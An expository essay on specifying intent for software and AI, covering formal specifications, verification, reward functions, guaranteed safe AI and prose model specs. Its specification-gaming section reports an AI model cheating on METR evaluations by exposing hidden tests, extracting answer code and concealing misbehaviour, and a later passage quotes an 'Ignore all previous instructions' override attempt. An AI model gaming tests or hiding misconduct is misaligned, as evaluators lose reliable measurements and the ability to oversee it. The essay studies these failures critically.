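Mathematicians can usually find an agreed definition for every term in a theorem, but people who ask for software often use terms that have no agreed definition. Programmers understand "remove duplicates from this list" in at least two ways. A language model will pick one and write the code, and many users now accept such code with little or no review, a habit the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding". Request-by-request translation has advanced further for software than for almost anything else, partly because a computer can automatically check a program against a specification.

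### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it was a mistake to give computers instructions in ordinary language. Programmers had long complained that computers obeyed instructions containing obvious errors, and some hoped for machines that would understand English instead. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), Dijkstra replied that formal notation is a privilege, not a burden, because a formal text has to follow only a few simple rules, and these exclude a lot of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language.

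A manager can ask in English for a list of customers sorted by importance without noticing that the company's records contain nothing about importance. If she writes the request in a database language, she has to name a column to sort by, and she immediately discovers that there isn't one for importance.

Dijkstra also doubted that English would save work. A machine that does more of the interpreting is harder to build, and communicating with it can take more effort on both sides. He pointed to the history of mathematics, which in his view stalled in ancient Greece because the Greeks relied on words and pictures, and advanced again once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and others designed symbols.

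Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in English would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". Language models now write working programs from English, but using them is still difficult because the user has to find out afterwards whether the code does what they meant. The formal rules of a programming language only exclude nonsense, so they don't help when a request has two sensible meanings. For example, removing duplicates from a list could mean keeping one copy of each repeated item or deleting every copy, and a programming language accepts either version.

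### From one test to a complete specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes that people go on making requests in English while language models help them write specifications as well as code. A computer can then check the code against the specification. By intent formalisation he means translating what a user wants into such checkable statements, which can take four forms:

- A test gives one input and the output the user expects.
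- A contract in ordinary code gives a condition that results must meet, and the computer checks it whenever the program runs.
- A logical contract, in a language such as Dafny, can cover every possible input. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code always meets it.
- A domain-specific language is a notation for one narrow kind of task. A description in it is complete enough for another program to generate the code.

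Lahiri distinguishes formalising intent from autoformalisation, which in his usage aims to translate a whole text faithfully. Someone formalising intent can start with a single test where the request is likely to be misunderstood, and add more only if the software needs it. The stronger forms take a lot of time. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) report in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* that writing and maintaining formal specifications can lengthen software development by up to 30%.

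### Two ways to remove duplicates

Suppose a programmer wants to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears more than once. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from a collection of programming problems. The problem's author wanted [1, 3, 4].

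They asked GPT-4 to write postconditions, which are conditions that must hold when a function has finished. One of its suggestions, meant for the reading that keeps one copy, checks that the result has as many distinct values as the original list. Another, for the author's reading, amounts to the first line below, where count(x) is how often x occurs in the original list. Lahiri adds the second line:

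∀x (x ∈ result → count(x) = 1)

∀x (count(x) = 1 → x ∈ result)

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires the result to include every such number. The table applies all three checks to five possible results.

| Result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Same number of distinct values | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | passes | fails | passes |
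| [1, 3, 4] | fails | passes | passes |
| [ ] (empty) | fails | passes | fails |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | fails | passes | passes |
| [5, 6, 7, 8] | passes | fails | fails |

The check for distinct values accepts [5, 6, 7, 8], which is unrelated to the original list. The first line alone accepts an empty list. Adding Lahiri's second line rules this out, but the two lines together still accept [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate the function was meant to remove. They also accept the right numbers in any order.

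Researchers describe such failures in terms of soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. A condition that is always true is sound but useless, because it rejects nothing. In practice, researchers estimate both properties from tests. If [1, 3, 4] is the right answer, Lahiri's two lines pass the soundness test in the table and reject three of the four wrong results, which gives a completeness of 75%. If the user wanted [1, 2, 3, 4], the same lines would be unsound, so the scores depend on somebody having supplied the right answer.

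Such tests can still find mistakes that experts miss. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it required only that every element of the result be in both lists, with no repeats, and an empty result always meets that condition. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" corrected the specification by also requiring the result to include every element found in both lists. The automated tests found several other errors that the reviewers had missed in the same set of specifications.

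Endres and colleagues also tested whether generated postconditions could catch real bugs. In a widely used Java mathematics library, a comment described a function as returning "a new line with reversed direction", but the function kept only about ten digits of the direction, which caused errors far from the origin. GPT-4, which had not seen the bug report, wrote a check that the new direction was exactly the negative of the old one, and the faulty function failed it. Across a collection of hundreds of real bugs, the generated postconditions caught 64, which Lahiri gives as one in eight. These included some that an established tool, Daikon, had missed. Daikon infers rules from what a program does when it runs, so it cannot use the comments.

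Language models are better at writing conditions that cover part of a task than conditions that cover all of it. For a function that replaces spaces with other characters, GPT-4 wrote an incorrect condition when it tried to capture the whole task. When asked for only one aspect, it correctly required the result to contain no spaces, but a function that always returned an empty text would also meet that condition. Beg and colleagues' review of other tools also found that single assertions were more reliable than full contracts.

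### When the pump has to stop

Many requirements concern what a system does over time. Linear temporal logic, a common notation for them, treats time as an endless series of steps. G means that something is true at every step, X that it is true at the next step, and F that it is true now or at some later step. "After an alarm the pump stops" could become any of these formulas, where F≤5 sets a limit of five steps:

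G(alarm → F stopped)

G(alarm → X stopped)

G(alarm → F≤5 stopped)

| What happens | Eventually | At the next step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump stops one step after the alarm | true | true | true |
| It stops four steps after the alarm | true | false | true |
| It stops a thousand steps after the alarm | true | false | false |
| No alarm ever sounds | true | true | true |

An engineer would probably reject the "eventually" version, since it lets the pump run for a thousand steps. No test could show that a pump had violated it, because a pump that is still running might stop later.

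All three formulas also allow the pump to start again one step after it stops. To keep it off until someone presses a reset button, the engineer could write G(alarm → X(stopped U reset)), where U means "until". But the standard U also requires that someone eventually presses the button, which the pump cannot ensure.

The last row of the table follows from the meaning of the arrow. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false, so a design with a mistake that prevents the alarm from ever sounding will pass verification under all three versions. The engineer has to check separately that the alarm can sound, and add a requirement for when it must.

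*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested how well six language models write formulas in this logic. Each model translated 15 requirements from software documents, five times each. On average, the share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

One seemingly simple requirement, which permits manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions, was among the hardest to translate. Only 17% of the models' translations were correct. A typical wrong formula made override available when neither condition applied, but placed no restriction on it when one did. A system that always allowed override would therefore satisfy the formula but violate the requirement. Another rule said that only the person who started a call may talk while others listen, and many formulas covered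 the talker or the listeners but not both.

Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But 15 requirements are too few to measure how often such errors occur in general, and the formula about manual override looks plausible even to someone who knows a little of the notation. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that choosing the best of several attempts requires someone who can read temporal logic, so in practice the first attempt matters most.

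The models in that study received requirements that people had already written out one by one. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, started with longer descriptions of robots at work, such as one delivering coffee. The researchers had drawn up 71 requirements from these descriptions by hand. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 28 of them, including limits related to battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance.

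In a separate test, the model translated the researchers' own requirements into 72 formal queries. The verification software accepted 95.8% of them as well formed, but only 34.7% exactly matched the researchers' versions. Exact matching is too strict, because it rejects "B and A" when the researchers wrote "A and B". When queries that a language model judged equivalent were included, the share counted as correct rose to 77.8%. That figure is less certain than one based on human review, because automated judges of mathematical translations have made serious mistakes. No check of the queries would reveal a requirement that the model had left out at the start.

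### A translation that records its steps

In *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, Gordon and Matskevich (2023) reject using learned models to translate English into specifications. They object that nobody can guarantee a sensible result, trace a surprising one to its cause, or correct how a model interprets a single word. Their program translates a limited part of English inside the proof checker Lean, using a dictionary and a few grammar rules much like Montague's.

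For "four is even", the dictionary lists "four" as a noun phrase meaning 4, and "even" as an adjective meaning the property of being even. "Is" needs an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left, and its meaning is λp λx p(x). The program then combines the words in two steps:

1. "Is even" puts even in place of p, which gives λx even(x).
2. "Four is even" puts 4 in place of x, which gives even(4).

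Lean receives the formula even(4) as the claim to prove, along with a certificate that records which dictionary entry the program used for each word and which rules combined the entries. If the formula is wrong, a reader can find and change the entry responsible.

In tests on descriptions from a programming textbook, the program could translate all of them correctly, although the researchers had to reword some to fit its small dictionary. Somebody also has to write an entry for every new technical term. A language model can handle unfamiliar wording without this preparation. Newcomb and Ochoa also had their models explain each formula. These explanations may help a reader notice a mistake, but they are generated text too, and nothing ensures that they are accurate or describe how the model arrived at the formula.

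The tool nl2spec combines some of the advantages of both methods. A language model produces the formula and a list matching each phrase to the part it became, so the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. However, even a perfect record of the translation cannot establish what the user wanted. If the dictionary defines "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy, Gordon and Matskevich's certificate will show that definition, but only the user knows whether it is right.

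### Where verified software still fails

3DGen is at the most complete end of Lahiri's range. In this system, several AI agents read the English documents that define internet standards and describe the message formats in a language called 3D. An existing tool then generates code for reading such messages, with a proof that the code follows the description and uses memory safely. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has produced verified code for 20 standard formats. Like the Ford assembly language, 3D covers a narrow field in which designers know in advance what people will need to express. The proof starts from the 3D description, so the agents rely on generated tests to find errors in the step from English to 3D.

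*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), examines what can go wrong despite such proofs. The researchers studied three research systems in which several computers had to keep shared data consistent. Developers had proved by machine that each system met its specification, but the researchers still found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
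|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to networks and disks | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications and checks | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the verified systems, which is strong evidence in favour of verification. They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for these errors. Protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly, and comparable unverified systems had many such errors. The bugs they did find came mainly from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. One server crashed when a request arrived in pieces, because its programmers had assumed that requests would always arrive whole. One verification tool could report that any program was correct, even one that contradicted itself, if the software doing the proof had crashed.

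The two bugs in specifications and checks did not make the existing servers misbehave, but they would have let faulty ones pass. In a system called IronFleet, a server that received the same request twice correctly carried it out only once. If the request is to add 1 to a counter, for example, carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. But the specification did not require this protection. Fonseca and colleagues removed it by changing seven lines of code, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that the property they had set out to prove did not, as they understood the term, include this protection. Fonseca and colleagues read the term differently and thought that most users would expect the protection.

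The other mistake was in a check meant to confirm that a photo was visible whenever its announcement was. The code tested the announcement's visibility twice and never the photo's, so the check always succeeded.

Developers can look for gaps in a specification by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that broke code at random, and it found ways to disable IronFleet's protection against repeated requests without failing verification. Someone still had to decide whether the gap mattered. IronFleet's developers kept their specification and added a comment saying what it did not cover.

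### Asking the user about disputed cases

Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A computer can compare code with a specification, or a specification with tests, but people or language models wrote all of these to express what somebody wanted. When they disagree, the computer can detect the conflict but can't tell which one matches the user's intent. Even when they agree, they may contain the same misunderstanding.

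One reply is that users don't have to read formulas, because a few well-chosen questions will reveal what they want. Lahiri and his colleagues built this idea into TiCoder, first described in 2022. TiCoder has a language model write several programs and tests, and shows the user a test that some of the programs pass and others fail. In one of Lahiri's examples, the user wants the shared elements of two lists, and TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, and TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats.

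TiCoder prefers tests that about half of the candidates pass, so that either answer from the user eliminates about half of them. In the best case, five answers reduce 32 candidates to one. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, simulated users who always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the top-ranked program was right rose by an average of about 46 percentage points.

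They also ran a study of TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of whom worked or studied at universities. For each of three tasks, participants decided which of five suggested programs, if any, was correct. Without TiCoder, they succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, which removed some of the faulty programs, they succeeded 84% of the time and found the work less demanding. In a third version, they had to supply the expected output themselves and succeeded 64% of the time, but with so few participants, the improvement over 40% could have been due to chance.

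One task helps explain the difference. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves wrote 3. It may be easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. But Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. In another task, though, every participant rejected the wrong answers TiCoder proposed, so people did not simply agree with whatever they saw.

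A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so a user who isn't sure should be able to skip the question. The study gave participants a written task and compared their choices with a reference program, so it measured whether they could apply someone else's intention rather than whether a few questions could bring out their own.

The method also depends on the candidate programs producing different outputs. If the language model always interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy, all its programs will return [1, 2, 3, 4], and TiCoder will not ask a user who wanted [1, 3, 4] which result they meant. More varied candidates reduce this risk, but Lahiri notes that producing enough of them becomes expensive for large programs.

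For short functions, the best method is probably to ask the user about disputed cases. The user can answer by looking at a few numbers, and the approved tests remain useful when someone changes the code later. Other questions are harder. An engineer may want only to prevent a burst pipe. To say correctly whether a pump may run for four steps after an alarm, she has to know how fast the pressure rises.

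## Goals given as formulas: reward functions and guaranteed safe AI

The engineer specifies what the pump's software must do, and a computer checks the finished program against that specification. In reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and error, a formula is the goal itself. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every action the machine could take in every situation. Training then adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total of these numbers.

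A reward function is a fully precise instruction. It has no ambiguous words or borderline cases, its meaning does not depend on who is speaking, and software can compute its value exactly. If precision were enough to make machines follow human intent, machines given reward functions should follow it reliably.

### Specification gaming

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts a case that OpenAI described in 2016. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing video game, with the game's points as the reward. The boat scored highly by circling around targets that earned points, and it never finished the race. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper,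 and the Roomba learned to drive backwards. Both machines did what their formulas rewarded. The programmer could add a penalty for rear collisions, but he had not foreseen that he would need it.

Specification gaming now also interferes with measuring what AI systems can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model completes it in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

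METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

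| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

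The automatic tests applied a precise standard, and some of the cheating met it. To separate cheating from honest success, METR needed human judgement about whether the model had solved the task within the constraints the task's author expected. The program steering the racing boat had no information about what a race is for. But METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, which suggests that failing to understand what people wanted was not its only problem.

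### An objective that leaves something out

Careful design would not always prevent cases like these. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, if a fixed formula leaves out anything people value, a machine that keeps maximising it will eventually make them worse off than they were at the start.

Suppose a city has 10 units of money to divide between roads and parks. Roads get a and parks get b, so a + b = 10. The residents' utility, which measures how good they find the result, is ln a + ln b. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 5 to 10. But an official tells the budgeting machine to maximise only ln a.

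| Roads (a) | Parks (b) | Machine's score (ln a) | Residents' utility (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The equal split is best for the residents. From the third row to the last, the machine's score rises by only 0.01, while the residents' utility falls by 4.6. As b approaches 0, their utility falls without limit. The formula ln a is neither vague nor wrong, since the residents do value roads.

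Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any number of things that people value, when the machine's formula mentions only some of them. For any level of utility, however low, the machine will eventually bring people down to it or below. This requires several assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each thing, but resources are limited, so the machine can increase one thing indefinitely only by reducing another.
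- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one of the omitted things can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The machine pursues the same formula as far as it can, and nobody stops it or changes its objective.

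The city example shows how much depends on these conditions. If the residents' utility were simply a + b, every split would give them 10, and the machine could do no harm. If a law guaranteed the parks at least 1 unit, utility could not fall below 2.20. (The example is a close relative of the theorem, not strictly an instance of it, because the theorem allows each quantity to take any value, including negative ones.)

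Many things that people value have a natural minimum, so the unlimited loss is partly a product of the mathematics. But a formula can do harm even when losses have a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with 5 for each quantity, so an early test would suggest that the formula works. If the machine continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each,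 and the total is only 14.1.

One remedy in the paper is to keep changing the objective. If the city starts with 2 units for roads and 8 for parks, ln a is a good objective until the split is equal, and then the official should replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can produce steady improvement if people always reward whatever matters most at the moment. The proof also requires that the machine waste nothing, change the world slowly enough for people to react, and leave them able to change its objective. Another remedy is to have the machine leave unchanged everything its formula does not mention. The authors admit this is difficult when nobody has a list of those things.

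Formulas can also go wrong by rewarding too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, at least for the example it analyses, that a small reward for something useful only as a means can be enough to cause misalignment. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 for each parcel and delivers one every hundred steps, an average of 1 per step. Its designer adds a reward of 5 for each step at the charging station, because robots need power. The robot now earns most by never leaving the station. The paper's example also sets the reward for the means at a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

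### Why contracts have gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would fix a worker's pay for every action in every situation, much as a reward function fixes a machine's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such contracts are usually impossible to write, and they think reward functions have gaps for largely the same reasons. People cannot foresee every situation, and working through even the foreseeable ones takes too much effort. A court may be unable to verify some outcomes, just as engineers may not know how to train a machine towards some goals. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

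Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. In one of their examples, a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably do not mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

Economic research on contracts also suggests that more precision is not always better. A school can easily measure test scores but not how well a teacher encourages creative problem-solving. If it pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on everything else, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for self-driving cars. Engineers can reward speed precisely but find it hard to reward courtesy to other drivers, so they may get better driving by rewarding speed less.

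Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a worker who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, the robot will knock it over, since its reward does not depend on the vase. The worker will walk around it even though her contract does not mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

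A rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the worker should probably save time and let the vase break, unless the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can find out what a community's norms require in each case, instead of having a fixed set of norms built in. Since 2018, language models have acquired much of the everyday knowledge this would need. But a worker also has her own reasons to respect an implied term, while a machine that can predict people's objections to a broken vase still needs an objective that gives those objections some weight.

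### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that it is hard to specify what people want. They still think formal methods can make powerful AI safe, because tests alone can miss serious failures. Their proposal has three parts, which engineers could build in weaker or stronger forms:

| Part | What it must contain | Weak form | Strong form |
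|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, and of how uncertain this is | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have checked completely, or that follows provably from physics |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | Prose that another AI system interprets | Hand-written formal rules for safety in a broad sense |
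| Verifier | A method that proves the AI meets the specification, or limits the probability that it does not | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

For a self-driving car, the world model would include the car's own parts, other road users, the weather and the road layout. The specification could be a set of rules, presumably with avoiding collisions ranked above staying in lane. The verifier would check that the car follows these rules in every situation the model covers. While the car drove, other software would check that the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over with a smaller set of rules.

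Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely. The city's formula, ln a, fails this requirement because the machine can always score a little more by taking money from the parks. A rule such as "Parks get at least 1 unit" would be acceptable, since any budget that gives the parks that much satisfies it completely.

### Modelling the physical world

The guarantee applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. In a simple case that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a verifier proves a plan safe for n steps, and the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls as the number of steps grows, much as small doubts add up in Cyc's long arguments. To guarantee a 99% probability of safety over 1,000 steps, ε could be at most about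 1 in 100,000.

The world may be too complex for anyone to build a model this good. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include a measure of its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate models are possible. The second reply is less convincing, because the AI's own model might be accurate but unreadable, and the proposal needs a model that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable.

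It avoids this by listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the machine to be safe whatever they choose. This works when the list is short. But a car that had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did, including jumping in front of it, could hardly drive through a town.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A company might conclude that a self-driving car is safe after a million miles without an accident, but other drivers might behave more aggressively once they got used to such cars. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, though it does not make an accurate model easier to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that machines could learn world models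 from experience, in a form that software can analyse, and correct them as they act. It presents this as a vision for future research, although some of the components already exist.

### Defining harm

The specification is also hard to write. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The company could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then it would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. The term "harm" is also vague, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Honesty is also hard to specify. Quanta Magazine notes that people may want an assistant to hold back the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety.

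Engineers could measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as the number of complaints. But a system that minimises complaints may do so in ways that leave people no better off. Engineers could also train a neural network to recognise harm from examples, as Wolfram suggested for grading fruit, but the examples might fit several definitions of harm that give different results for new cases.

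Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. They expect AI to help by criticising draft definitions and finding cases where two drafts give different results, much as TiCoder does for short programs. That would help people see what a definition implies, but they would still have to decide which result they want. Much of the formalising also remains to be done, since the paper's example specification for a household robot, "ensuring no harm comes to humans", is still in English.

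### Leaving people out of the specification

Some engineers who verify software go further and argue against specifying an AI system's goal at the level of human values. Evolution did not shape human values to be easy to describe in code, so a full specification of them would be extremely long. Long specifications contain mistakes, partly because any two requirements can interact. Ten requirements have 45 pairs to check, and a hundred have 4,950.

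These engineers have in mind a precedent from software verification. To prove that a program written in the language C works, they need a formal description of C, which is complicated and easy to get wrong. But if they also verify the compiler (which turns the program into instructions for the processor) and the processor, their final theorem only has to describe what the finished device does. A mistake in the description of C will then either make the proof fail or have no effect on the device. Similarly, an AI system might build detailed models of people as a step towards a simpler goal that doesn't mention people.

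They also argue that nature has many levels, from atoms and cells to organisms and societies, and that nothing in nature singles out individual human beings as the level whose goals an AI should serve. People can reply that they don't need a justification from nature, because they are the ones who build these systems and live with the results.

The engineering argument deserves more attention, but it depends on finding a suitable simpler goal. People can agree on what a device should do without mentioning C. An AI system would need a goal that a machine could achieve only if people also did well. Any other goal would omit everything people value, which is the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

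### Forbidding a few things

A more modest idea is to formalise particular prohibitions and leave the rest of the goal informal. Dalrymple and colleagues list several examples they consider achievable soon, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Engineers already prove that some robots avoid collisions. Formalising these rules doesn't require a theory of human welfare, and each rule covers one kind of machine with a limited set of actions.

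If the official in charge of the city's budget keeps ln a as the objective but forbids giving the parks less than 1 unit, the machine will choose 9 and 1. The residents' utility is then 2.20, which is much better than the steep fall without the minimum but worse than the 3.22 they could have had. The machine gives the parks only the minimum, so a badly chosen minimum would do little good. The rule also wouldn't protect other things the residents may need, such as libraries.

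The terms of a prohibition can be hard to define too. A DNA synthesiser can check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, but a slightly altered sequence may be just as dangerous without being on the list. Widening the rule to "anything dangerous" would bring back the problem of defining harm. A machine can also obey most prohibitions by doing nothing, so people still need another way to tell it what they want.

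Limited prohibitions are therefore the most promising use of formal specifications for AI. They can prevent harms that people have identified and can describe exactly, even when nobody can write down the whole goal, but they do not protect against harms that nobody has thought of.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's web page. When Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024, he wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check its outputs first.

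Late in 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million now goes to software tools that help AI systems write and check proofs. The programme will end in late 2027.

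ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to failure to model the physical world. Existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy and medical devices. But the programme's main demonstrations will now come from software, where engineers built most of what they have to model. There is good evidence that verification works for software. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. ARIA is offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a security product, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. AI tools will verify the products, and other teams will try to break into them.

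Dalrymple expects proofs to be much harder for AI systems to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This would block tricks like exposing a hidden set of tests, if the proof checker has no bugs. Specifications could still have gaps, as IronFleet's did. Ammann expects that people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions as AI systems write more of the proofs. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people state their goals and find hidden assumptions, and research on how groups that disagree about acceptable risks can settle on one specification.

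## Instructions in ordinary prose: how language models are directed today

The companies that make the leading language models write long documents in ordinary English about how a model should behave, then train the model to interpret them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of safety specifications, the weakest kind is prose that another AI system interprets, which is the kind general-purpose models have.

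Training still uses a number as the reward, but the number now comes from a model's reading of the prose. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this works in Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced in 2022:

1. A model answers a request that might be harmful.
2. A copy of the model criticises the answer in light of one principle, picked at random from a list.
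3. The first model rewrites its answer. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model produces pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that fits a principle better. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers like the winners.

One of Anthropic's early principles favoured the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Nobody has to turn this phrase into a formula, but the judge model has to interpret it every time it applies the principle.

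### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. The October 2025 version ranks instructions on five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules, which mostly forbid serious harm, rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set them. Instructions from developers, who build products on the model, rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank last, and context alone is enough to override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

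The model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then drop any that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to act as an algebra tutor and never give the full solution. The pupil types "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the answer. Because the developer outranks the pupil, the model should offer a hint instead.

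A programmer could encode this ranking, much as Catala encodes which legal definition takes priority. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction.

Encoding how the model should read each instruction would be much harder. OpenAI wants it to follow the spirit as well as the letter, using context and background knowledge to work out what the person is after, roughly as Grice expected of a listener. For instance, the model should consider that a user may have left out a "not". Without evidence otherwise, it should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person wants. Cyc's staff spent decades writing down this kind of background knowledge, but OpenAI can refer to it in a sentence because the model has already learned much of it from text.

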